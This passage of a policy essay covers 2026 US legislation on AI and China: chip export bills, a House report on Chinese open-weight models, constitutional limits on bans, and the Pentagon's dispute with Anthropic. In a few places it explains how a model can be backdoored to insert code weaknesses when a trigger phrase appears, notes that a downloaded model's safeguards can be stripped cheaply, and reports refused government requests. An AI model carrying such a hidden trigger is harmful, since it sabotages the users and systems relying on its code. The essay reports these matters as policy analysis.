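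The sponsors were willing to accept a modest first step. In June, Huizenga (2026) offered an amendment that began with an assessment, in consultation with the public, of possible tracking methods and incentives for companies to adopt them.

### From committee to the defence bill

In July 2026, Senate leaders planned to add both chip bills and the MATCH Act to a package of amendments to the next defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China by the Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own rules. Negotiators later softened it so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of facing an outright ban. Sales to China were expected to make up about a fifth of ASML's revenue in 2026.

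Beijing denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), but opposition at home mattered more. In September, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) described lobbying by the two chip designers to get the administration to remove or weaken the provisions. In November, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) argued for leaving chip controls out of the defence bill. Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, said they would harm the industry.

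The House passed its version of the defence bill by only 216 to 212, largely on party lines (Williams (2026), in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). If two members had switched from yes to no, the vote would have tied and the bill would have failed. By mid-October the full Senate had not passed a version, and the only Senate text was from the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). A must-pass bill gives other measures a way through Congress, but they have to wait until it is ready.

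The last obstacle was Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which is responsible for export controls. Faisal reported that leaders in both chambers had already agreed to include the three bills in the defense bill. Scott first signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). As of 5 December, the bills were not law and negotiators had not released the final package.

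### What the chip makers and the White House stood to lose

The Commerce Department's licences give some idea of the sums at stake. By 11 May 2026 it had approved 879,868 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that the two firms had asked to sell, according to a House Foreign Affairs Committee report described in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Approvals do not necessarily lead to sales. They included chips for four companies that the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military:

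Tencent 150,000 + Alibaba 75,000 + Baidu 43,000 + BYD 4,000 = 272,000 chips

272,000 ÷ 879,868 = 31% of the approved chips

Both sides could use these figures, Nvidia to argue that it had sold only what the government allowed, under strict conditions, and its critics to argue that the government was allowing too much. That is why the critics wanted Congress to take part in the decision.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had just returned from a trip to Asia with Trump, said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place". Trade diplomacy probably gave the White House another reason to keep control of chip sales, since a president can offer or withdraw licences in talks with Beijing but cannot trade away a ban passed by Congress. Publicly, though, the administration mainly cited revenue and keeping China dependent on American chips.

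By then Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had briefly stepped down amid allegations about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company. American officials were investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted restricted chips to China. Huang returned after Trump vouched for him, and Nash (2026), in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, reported that this increased bipartisan support for tighter limits.

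Senators questioned Huang on 3 December, shortly after Scott's endorsement. He said he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*), but he maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the committee's senior Democrat, blamed the government as well, asking why it had let him put national security at risk for profit (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he refused to testify on 17 December.

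The scandal may explain why Scott finally agreed and why Nvidia's resistance weakened, but it cannot explain why the chip bills got into the Senate package, because that had happened in July. Nvidia had also stopped shipping H200 chips to China by November, so a ban would cost it less than it would have a year earlier. Banks complained at the hearing that Huang now claimed to support the kind of restrictions his company had paid to defeat.

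### Renting chips through the cloud

A Chinese company can train an AI model without importing chips by renting time on them in another country, such as Malaysia. It sends its data and code to the data centre over the internet and downloads the trained model. American export law covers the shipment of the chips to Malaysia but was not written with this kind of rental in mind.

The Remote Access Security Act, introduced in April 2025, would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access, as it does for exports. It would apply to cloud companies that rent out controlled chips. The House passed it by a large majority in January 2026, but it then stalled in the Senate. It still went further than any of the chip measures did as separate bills.

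Other measures have since addressed many of the same issues. The administration moved to block China's remote access to the latest chips in November 2026, within weeks of the Megaspeed allegations. Because of Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, the AI OVERWATCH text in the defence negotiations also covers Chinese firms' use of chips in overseas data centres. Once officials wanted to act, they did so much faster than Congress, as they had with the ban on BGI's imports.

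ByteDance is now part of this dispute too. On 18 November, the House select committee on China asked Microsoft for a briefing after reports that the company was negotiating to sell ByteDance AI cloud services and access to OpenAI's models. In the committee's statement, *Moolenaar* (2026), the chairman said that Microsoft should not sell ByteDance any AI tools.

### The November 2026 report on Chinese models

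Two days later the same committee and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on American companies that use Chinese AI. It concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. According to their announcement, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees had opened the investigation in April with letters to companies. They then obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also held classified briefings and consulted American AI developers.

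The committees reached five findings:

- American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of this use is hard to track.
- The models spread because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones, and America lacks an open-weight alternative that can compete on price and performance.
- Much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.
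- Beijing deliberately promotes open-weight models to make other countries dependent on them, and their developers have begun to charge for some uses.
- The risks are growing as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss differences in how they behave.

The report's most alarming evidence is an American developer's finding, in September 2026, that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. The model performed about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that its developer had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

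The evidence about Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor is less alarming. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where one AI assistant handles about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid a Chinese developer, and the committees do not appear to have accused any of the three of breaking the law. Running a model on an American server does not by itself send customers' data to Alibaba, so this case differs from TikTok's. The committees called the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", so their report cannot establish how common the use of Chinese models is.

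The chairmen compared Chinese AI with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American phone companies bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison is reasonable as a warning about dependence, but a downloaded model would be harder to remove than phone equipment, because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) described the report as cautioning American firms against the models.

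The committees grouped their recommendations under five headings: building an American alternative, knowing which models are running, sharing information about threats, penalising those who extract American models' capabilities, and setting durable rules with allies. A general ban on businesses using Chinese models is not among the headings. Members had already started on the first aim. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Two senior House Republicans also urged Trump to back cheap American models (The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*).

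### Copying a model through its answers

The third finding concerns distillation, in which a developer trains one AI model on the answers of another. The developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers, without needing the stronger model's code or parameters. Companies often do this legitimately with their own models. The committees cited federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers had distilled American models without permission, using fake accounts and proxy networks, which hide where requests come from.

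Congress had apparently passed no law specifically against this when the committees recommended penalizing it. Such a law should meet less resistance from industry than the chip bills did, because it would benefit American AI developers. It would be hard to enforce, though, since the offenders are abroad and hide their identities.

### Bills that would bind American developers

The clearest comparison is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced on 29 September 2025. It would apply to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, wherever they are based. Before releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a developer would have to submit it to a Department of Energy testing programme or be fined at least $1 million a day. The programme would examine foreign threats, such as adversaries turning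 a model into a weapon, along with other dangers like humans losing control of it, but the bill's duties would fall mostly on American companies.

The bill does not appear to have had a floor vote in either chamber. In October 2026, a bipartisan group of senators proposed a milder bill. It would have the Pentagon set reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for its large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). Companies that do not sell to the Pentagon would have no new duties.

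Even a bill against AI-generated child pornography, the Protecting Our Children in an AI World Act of 2025, had not advanced past introduction by June 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe's legislative tracker (2026).

The TAKE IT DOWN Act is an important exception. It bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. Senators introduced it on 16 January 2025, the House passed it 409 to 2, and Trump signed it on 19 May, 123 days after its introduction. It had nothing to do with China and did not need the defence bill. But it regulates people who post images and platforms that host them, and places no duties on companies for training powerful models.

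### Did the link to China make these bills faster?

The table gives the time from introduction to enactment or lapse, or to 5 December 2026 for bills still pending.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Main separate vote | Time taken | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on investment in Chinese AI | American investors | None | About 9 months | Law, through the defence bill |
| GAIN AI Act | American chip companies | None | At least 3 months | Dropped from the defence bill in December 2025 |
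| AI OVERWATCH Act | American chip companies | Committee, 42–2 | 351 days so far | In the defence negotiations |
| Chip Security Act | American chip companies | Committee, 42–0 | 569 days so far | In the defence negotiations |
| Remote Access Security Act | Cloud companies | Passed the House | About 20 months so far | Not law |
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | Federal agencies | None | About 22 months so far | Apparently not law |
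| No Adversarial AI Act | Federal agencies | None | About 17 months so far | Apparently not law |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Frontier AI developers | None | About 14 months so far | Apparently not law |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Users and platforms | House, 409–2 | 123 days | Law |

None of the AI bills moved nearly as fast as the TikTok law, which became law 50 days after it was introduced. If Trump signs the defence bill on 18 December, as he did in 2025, the AI OVERWATCH Act will have taken 364 days, about seven times as long.

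Foreign-threat framing helped in the House Foreign Affairs Committee, where the chip bills received almost every vote. But its members routinely work on foreign threats, and they had been just as united before. In May 2024 they approved the ENFORCE Act, on exports of AI systems, by 43 to 3 (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* (2024)), but the bill lapsed the following January. A lopsided committee vote is therefore weak evidence that a bill about China will become law.

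The comparison with the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill suggests that a link to China improves a bill's chances, but the bills differ in other ways. The chip measures restrict particular sales, while the testing bill would give officials a say over every major new AI model. Members who dislike regulation could object to the testing bill whether or not anyone mentioned China.

The chip bills differ from the TikTok law mainly because they would cost American companies sales, while a foreign company bore most of the cost of the TikTok law. The administration also helped write the TikTok law, whereas the president wanted the chip sales to continue. Calling China a threat made it hard for members to vote no in public, but Nvidia and the White House still got a measure removed in private negotiations, without a vote.

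## Would an AI law built on the same model survive in court?

Congress could probably ban a named Chinese chatbot app that sends Americans' data to China, because the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law based on the government's interest in keeping such data from China. The ruling gives much less support to a ban on a Chinese model that runs on American servers, and almost none to a licensing scheme for American developers, though such a scheme might survive for other reasons. Courts have not settled whether an AI model or its answers count as speech, so any prediction about these laws is less certain.

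### A Chinese chatbot app that sends data to China

Suppose a Chinese company offers a chatbot in American app stores and keeps the conversations on servers in China. If the company were ByteDance, the president would not need to make a designation, since the TikTok law already covers every app ByteDance operates. For any other company, he would have to use the law's general designation power, which probably does not cover an ordinary chatbot.

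The company would easily meet most of the conditions, since it has its headquarters in an adversary country and a popular chatbot soon passes one million monthly users. But the power covers only apps whose users can see one another's posts, and users of an ordinary chatbot see only their own conversations. Such an app therefore appears to fall outside the law, no matter how much data it collects.

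Many chatbots also let people share a conversation through a link. The government could argue that this meets the law's requirement that one or more users can view content other users have generated. The company would reply that Congress was describing social media, and that the model wrote most of the shared text. It could also remove the sharing button, and it would have plenty of time to do so because the president must report to Congress at least 30 days before making a determination. A chatbot with a public feed of users' images or conversations would be much easier to designate.

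If the government used the general power, the company could also argue that the exemption for review apps requires strict scrutiny, a question the Supreme Court left open. A court that agreed might strike down only the exemption and leave the designation in place, but the government would have a harder case than it had against TikTok.

Congress could avoid both problems by naming the app. The government would then base its argument on the data the app collects, and that argument might be stronger than it was against TikTok. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their legal troubles and their employers' unpublished plans, which can reveal more than a list of videos they watched. The same Chinese laws would oblige companies to help the intelligence services.

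The challengers would stress the "inherent narrowness" of the TikTok ruling. The justices relied on the app's 170 million American users, the range of data it collected and a long official record. The government would have a weaker case against an app with two million users if its evidence were only a few press reports.

Unlike TikTok, a Chinese AI developer might have no American subsidiary, and so might have no right to make a free speech claim. Its American users, who have a right to receive information, might have to bring the case instead. Their loss would be fairly small if they could use the same model through an American host.

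A court would therefore probably decide the case on evidence about what data the app collects and who in China can obtain it. If Congress had assembled that evidence in public, the law would probably survive.

### The same model on American servers

If an American company downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, as Airbnb does with Qwen, nothing a customer types has to leave the United States. That largely removes the data argument, which was the only ground on which the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law. The government would still worry that the model might repeat Beijing's views or leave out what Beijing censors, and that it might contain a hidden flaw.

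The worry that Chinese models will spread Beijing's views is the weaker basis for a law. The D.C. Circuit accepted the risk of covert manipulation as a justification in 2024, but that case concerned a feed ByteDance could adjust every day. A downloaded model stays as its developer released it unless its new owner changes it. Researchers can question it about Tiananmen Square as often as they like and publish the results, and the company using it can retrain it. Because manipulation is easier to expose in such a model than in a private feed, milder remedies such as labelling would work better than they would for TikTok.

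The government's best argument is that a model could contain a hidden flaw. A developer can train a model to write sound computer code until a particular phrase appears in a request, and then to insert a weakness that an attacker can use. The danger comes from what the software does, whatever the model says about politics. The House committees' warning that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave would support this argument, but the discovery of such a flaw in a widely used Chinese model would support it much more.

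Challengers would argue that security was an excuse for suppressing foreign ideas. The TikTok ruling makes that argument harder to win, because under it a suspect motive does not invalidate a law that Congress would have passed anyway for a neutral reason. The Harvard Law Review's *First Amendment — Freedom of Speech — Social Media — TikTok Inc. v. Garland* objects that the Court has not applied this rule in cases about religion, where a neutral reason does not save a law that officials adopted out of hostility to a faith. If members of Congress spent the debate complaining about communist propaganda, a judge could reasonably doubt that they would have acted on computer security alone.

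A ban on an AI model would also lack a useful option to sell, like the one that helped the TikTok law survive in court. Selling the model's developer would not affect the copies that thousands of companies already hold. Congress would need to give companies another way to avoid the ban, such as letting them use any model that passed a security inspection.

The outcome would depend on whether the court saw the law as aimed at the model's answers or at its effects on computer systems. A ban that covered every use, even a student's question about history, would look aimed at the answers. A rule limited to power stations, hospitals and software that other companies rely on would be much easier to defend.

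### Are a model and its answers speech?

All of this assumes that the First Amendment applies. Courts have not settled whether it covers a model's answers or its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds.

The nearest precedents on model weights concern ordinary computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but let the government restrict what it does, which in that case was unlocking copy-protected DVDs. The reasoning in *Junger* fits weights less well than code, because no person writes weights and nobody can read them as a programmer reads source code. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and a ban on publication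 would interfere with that work.

The First Amendment question is harder still for a chatbot's answers, because it is unclear whose speech they would be. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the mother of a 14-year-old boy sued a chatbot company over his suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, was not prepared to hold at that early stage that those words were speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

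People who use AI to express themselves have a stronger free-speech claim. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a federal judge in California struck down a state law against deceptive election videos, treating the people who made and posted such videos as speakers. An American who publishes something a Chinese model helped to write would presumably have the same protection.

Legal scholars disagree about whether the First Amendment protects AI output. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that it protects much of it, partly because of readers' rights. Peter Salib disagreed in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), reasoning that developers do not choose or even know what a model will tell a particular user. Salib's argument is strong for a single unpredictable answer but weaker for a model's general character. Anthropic, for example,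 trains its Claude models on a written constitution that covers values such as privacy and political freedom. Choosing those values looks rather like an editor's choice, and the Supreme Court held in 2024 that social media companies engage in speech when they select and arrange other people's posts.

Readers' rights are probably the safest basis for protection because they do not depend on finding a human author. Judges who want to avoid deciding whether the First Amendment applies can assume that it does, as the justices did with TikTok, and then decide whether the law satisfies it. This works only when the government wins, because a court that struck down an AI law on free speech grounds would have to say whose speech it was protecting.

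### Making American hosts drop a foreign model

Congress could order American cloud companies and model libraries to stop offering a named Chinese model, without restricting users. This would closely follow the TikTok law, which binds app stores and hosting companies. The government could argue that the Supreme Court has already upheld such a law, and that a company renting out computers has no message of its own to protect.

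That last point holds for a cloud company that rents out machines and does not know what its customers run. It is less convincing for a library that selects, describes and ranks models for researchers, because such a library resembles a bookshop. The TikTok ruling did not decide what rights such intermediaries have.

Hosts could also reasonably object that they might not know what the law covers. TikTok is one app with one operator, but American companies adapt Chinese models, combine them with others and rename them. If a law banned "Qwen and its successors", a host would not know whether the ban covered a version that an American firm had retrained for six months. The Constitution requires laws to give fair notice of what they forbid, and judges apply that rule more strictly where speech is involved. If Congress also copied the TikTok law's penalty of $5,000 per user, a host could risk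 $500 million over a disputed model with 100,000 users. Many hosts would drop lawful models to be safe, which would strengthen the claim that the law restricted more speech than necessary.

Under intermediate scrutiny, it would be enough for the government to show that the danger would be greater without the law, even if the law did not remove the model from the country. But the government would still have to name a danger, and for a model running on American machines it would face the same difficulty as with a direct ban.

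A court would probably focus on which service the host had to stop providing. An order to stop sending Americans' prompts to servers in China would be justified by concerns about data collection and would very likely survive. An order to stop running the model for customers would depend on the evidence that the model had a security flaw. An order to stop distributing the weights would be the hardest to defend, because it would prevent people from studying the model, including those looking for flaws.

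### How courts treated the Pentagon's case against Anthropic

None of these laws would target an American developer. The best recent evidence of how judges treat security claims against an American developer is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

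On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke a law that would treat its products as essential and compel it to supply them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March under two statutes, which sent the dispute to two courts.

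On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*). The statute before her concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. She held that it targets covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term.

Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. An under secretary who was also negotiating the contract wrote the official explanation, a four-page memo, one business day after Hegseth's announcement. The under secretary argued that the risk had grown because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government first told Lin that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. A week later it dropped that claim and warned only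 that the company might tamper with future updates. It eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Hegseth had also threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security, which was hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. She objected to the much broader penalties, including the ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic, which the government conceded it had no statutory authority to impose. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

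Four weeks later, a divided D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the other statute. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), it upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude from its supply chain. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, pointed out that this statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. The restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped it from doing things that government users asked for. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation already under way.

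The evidence about refused requests is weaker than it sounds. The incident that the government cited repeatedly in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin also found that the company could not access its models once the Pentagon had installed them. But the restrictions were real, and a military buyer has good reason to want software that carries out its commands.

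| | California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk under the statute | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does openly restricting a product's use count? | No | Yes |
| Why the government acted, in the court's view | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| When the company was owed a hearing | Before the designation | Promptly afterwards was enough |
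| Result | For Anthropic on nearly all claims | For the government, 2–1 |

The courts reached different results partly because they applied different statutes and Lin was judging harsher measures. Their disagreement about motive is harder to explain, because both were looking at the same events. Lin compared the government's reasons with its conduct. The appeals court gave more weight to the Pentagon's judgement, as it had in April, when it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. In that April decision, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed one company's financial losses against court supervision of military AI during an active conflict.

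The majority's reading of "manipulate" has attracted the most criticism. The majority took the word to mean skilfully operating or controlling something, with no need for bad intent, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress was concerned with deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that the majority's definition would cover any contractor able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considered unreasonable. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) argues that the statute's legislative history supports the narrower reading.

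Henderson's reading seems to me to fit ordinary language better, because the statute lists "otherwise manipulate" after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function."

The majority can answer that Congress wrote "maliciously" next to only one item in the list, so it perhaps did not require malice for the others.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November.

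### Licensing or testing American developers

Suppose, finally, that Congress required American frontier AI developers to pass a government test or get a licence before releasing a model, on the ground that China might steal or misuse it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is close to this, though its tests would cover other dangers too.

The TikTok ruling would give the government little direct help in defending a licensing law for American-owned AI developers, because it depended on a foreign adversary's control over the company. The appeals ruling against Anthropic would not make up for this, since it concerned what the Pentagon buys. Courts give the government more freedom as a customer than as a regulator, and a licence would control what a developer could offer to everyone.

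The government would do better to argue that it was regulating a dangerous product. A rule covering every model above a set computing threshold would not favour any opinion, and a test of whether a model could hack a power grid would measure what the model can do. Judges would probably also defer to Congress's predictions about how a hostile state might use such a model, as they did with TikTok.

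Developers would call a licence a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. Courts are especially suspicious of such rules. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and a judge to review the decision promptly. The developers' argument depends on whether releasing a model is speech, which is unsettled, but a careful Congress would include those safeguards anyway.

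Testing a model's answers could raise a further legal problem. Checking whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent means judging the information it conveys, which may make the rule content-based. A court could still uphold such a rule. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups expert advice and training, even though the ban restricted speech because of what it communicated. Under that precedent, a test for help with chemical weapons would have a reasonable chance of surviving, but a test for "misinformation" or political bias would have very little.

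The case would probably depend on how much discretion the law gave officials. If the law set a fixed list of dangerous abilities, published tests and a deadline for the decision, judges could check whether officials had followed it. Letting officials refuse a licence to any developer they did not trust would invite the kind of retaliation Lin found in California, and the government's reasons would be much harder to verify.

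A testing requirement would be safer in court than licensing if the government couldn't block a model's release. If the main fear were that China would steal a model, Congress could require developers to guard the weights. That rule would restrict nobody's speech, and it would address the foreign threat more directly than testing the model's answers.

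## Which AI measures could pass quickly if a crisis were blamed on a foreign state?

The measures Congress could pass fastest are a ban on named Chinese AI apps, checks on where exported chips end up, and rules about who may rent American computing power. Security standards for American developers could also pass quickly if the crisis began with a theft. Mandatory testing has a fair chance of passing in 2027, for reasons that have little to do with China, and a halt to frontier training has very little chance. Congress has never passed an AI law in response to an attack, so these forecasts are inferences from the TikTok law, the bills that came after it, and the drafts and polls of late 2026.

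### The Congress that sits from January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, put them at 54 or more Senate seats and about 255 of the 435 House seats. They can pass a bill in the House within days without a single Republican. The Senate normally needs 60 votes to end debate, and Trump keeps his veto, as Revell (2026) pointed out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. On Mesa's figures, Democrats would need this many Republicans:

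To end debate in the Senate: 60 − 54 = 6

To override a veto in the Senate: 67 − 54 = 13

To override a veto in the House: 290 − 255 = 35

Thirty-five Republican votes is a lot for an ordinary AI bill, but 197 House Republicans voted for the TikTok bill a week after Trump came out against it. He was only a candidate then, though, and defying a sitting president is politically riskier.

Control of several committees will also change. Pallone is in line to lead House Energy and Commerce and wants to "rein in Big Tech", according to *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026). In 2024 he complained about the rushed TikTok bill and then voted for it. By custom the senior Democrat on a committee becomes its chair, so Warren would probably replace Scott at Senate Banking. Scott had been the last obstacle to the chip bills there. Any bill that hasn't become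 law by 3 January lapses, but its sponsors can reintroduce the same text that day.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, predicted that a law requiring the most powerful models to be tested and approved would pass in the first few months of 2027. He edits a newsletter on AI policy and plainly wants such a law. He made the prediction the morning after the election, when Democrats looked as if they might reach 56 Senate seats and need only four Republican votes. He speculates that Trump might sign because Trump hates losing and might change his advisers. Democrats also disagree among themselves. Bracy reports that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to curb the development of superintelligence, while Scott Peters, a moderate from California, called the party's AI discussion "pretty devoid of fact".

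### Six measures against the six conditions

The table applies the six conditions to each measure as things stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Named foreign-owned target | Short, narrow text | Cost mainly on a foreign firm | Draft agreed with the executive | Must-pass bill | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on named Chinese AI apps and models | Yes | For apps | For apps | No | Possible | Partly |
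| Location checks on exported chips | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | No | Partly | No | Partly | Possible | Partly |
| Security standards for American weights | No | Possible | No | No | Possible | Partly |
| Testing or licensing of frontier models | No | No | No | Partly | Possible | Partly |
| Halt to frontier training | No | No | No | No | None likely | Disputed |

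A crisis could quickly change the last three columns, but it would have much less effect on who pays. The White House might drop its objections, and investigators would publish evidence. Congress would probably need to pass emergency money for the victims, and that would be a must-pass bill, much as aid to Ukraine and Israel was in 2024.

### Banning Chinese apps and models

An app ban would affect the Chinese developer and users, who could switch to another chatbot, but a ban on Chinese models would force American companies like Airbnb to rebuild products around more expensive alternatives. Replacing an embedded model can take months, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China.

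The main public bills cover only government use, so sponsors of a nationwide ban would have to write a new bill. For an app, they could copy the TikTok law and change the names. For an AI model, they might prefer the government's December 2025 approach to foreign-made drones, which restricted new drone models but not the older ones that police forces, farmers and power companies had come to depend on. A similar rule for AI would let Airbnb keep its current system but block its next upgrade. Sponsors could add either ban to the defence bill or an emergency spending bill.

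The White House is the most likely obstacle. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, reports that officials were looking for ways to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them, such as procurement limits and security warnings. The Commerce Department had also considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to listed companies. By mid-October it had not listed Chinese developers over the copying of American models, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). Listing would do little to restrict open-weight models. Zhipu is already on the list, and anyone can still download its newest model.

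In November the Treasury and the White House science office discussed a milder measure that would require American companies to disclose on their websites that they use a Chinese model. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that the aim was to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. A disclosure rule could pass quickly because it is short and cheap to comply with. After an attack, the White House might well offer it in place of a ban.

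### Checking chips and cloud customers

Location checks are the furthest along, since the text is already written and leaders of both chambers have agreed to put it in the defence bill. Nvidia, AMD and their customers would pay for the checks. If Trump signs the bill with them included, a later crisis would mostly affect how fast and how widely officials apply them. If negotiators drop them, the sponsors will still have a finished text in January, and probably a friendlier chair of the Senate Banking Committee.

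Nvidia was the strongest opponent of chip controls, and it has lost a good deal of influence. At a House hearing in early December, Representative Brian Mast accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of "very willful blindness" about chips reaching China (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Trump could still resist tighter controls.

Identity checks would work like those at a bank. Before renting out large amounts of computing power, a cloud company would collect the customer's legal name, address and means of payment, find out who owns the business, and compare the answers with official records. It would refuse or report customers who failed. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed such a scheme for frontier AI in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and their smaller rivals would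 have to pay for the checks, and honest customers would have to prove who they were.

The government has already done some of the work needed to make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. On 19 January 2021, the day before he first left office, Trump signed an order telling the Commerce Department to require these checks. The department proposed a detailed rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when Biden's term ended. Congress could turn that proposal into a statute, perhaps by adding it to the Remote Access Security Act, and attach it to the defence bill. Cloud companies and privacy groups could slow it down. They would have a stronger case against checking every customer than against checking only the few who rent thousands of chips.

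### Guarding American model weights

A handful of frontier AI developers would bear the cost of security standards, and they already have commercial reasons to prevent theft. The standards could build on *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), in which Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research institute that often works for the Pentagon, described 38 ways to steal a model and five levels of protection. The highest level is meant to withstand a determined attack by the most capable states, and they judged that no developer could yet reach it.

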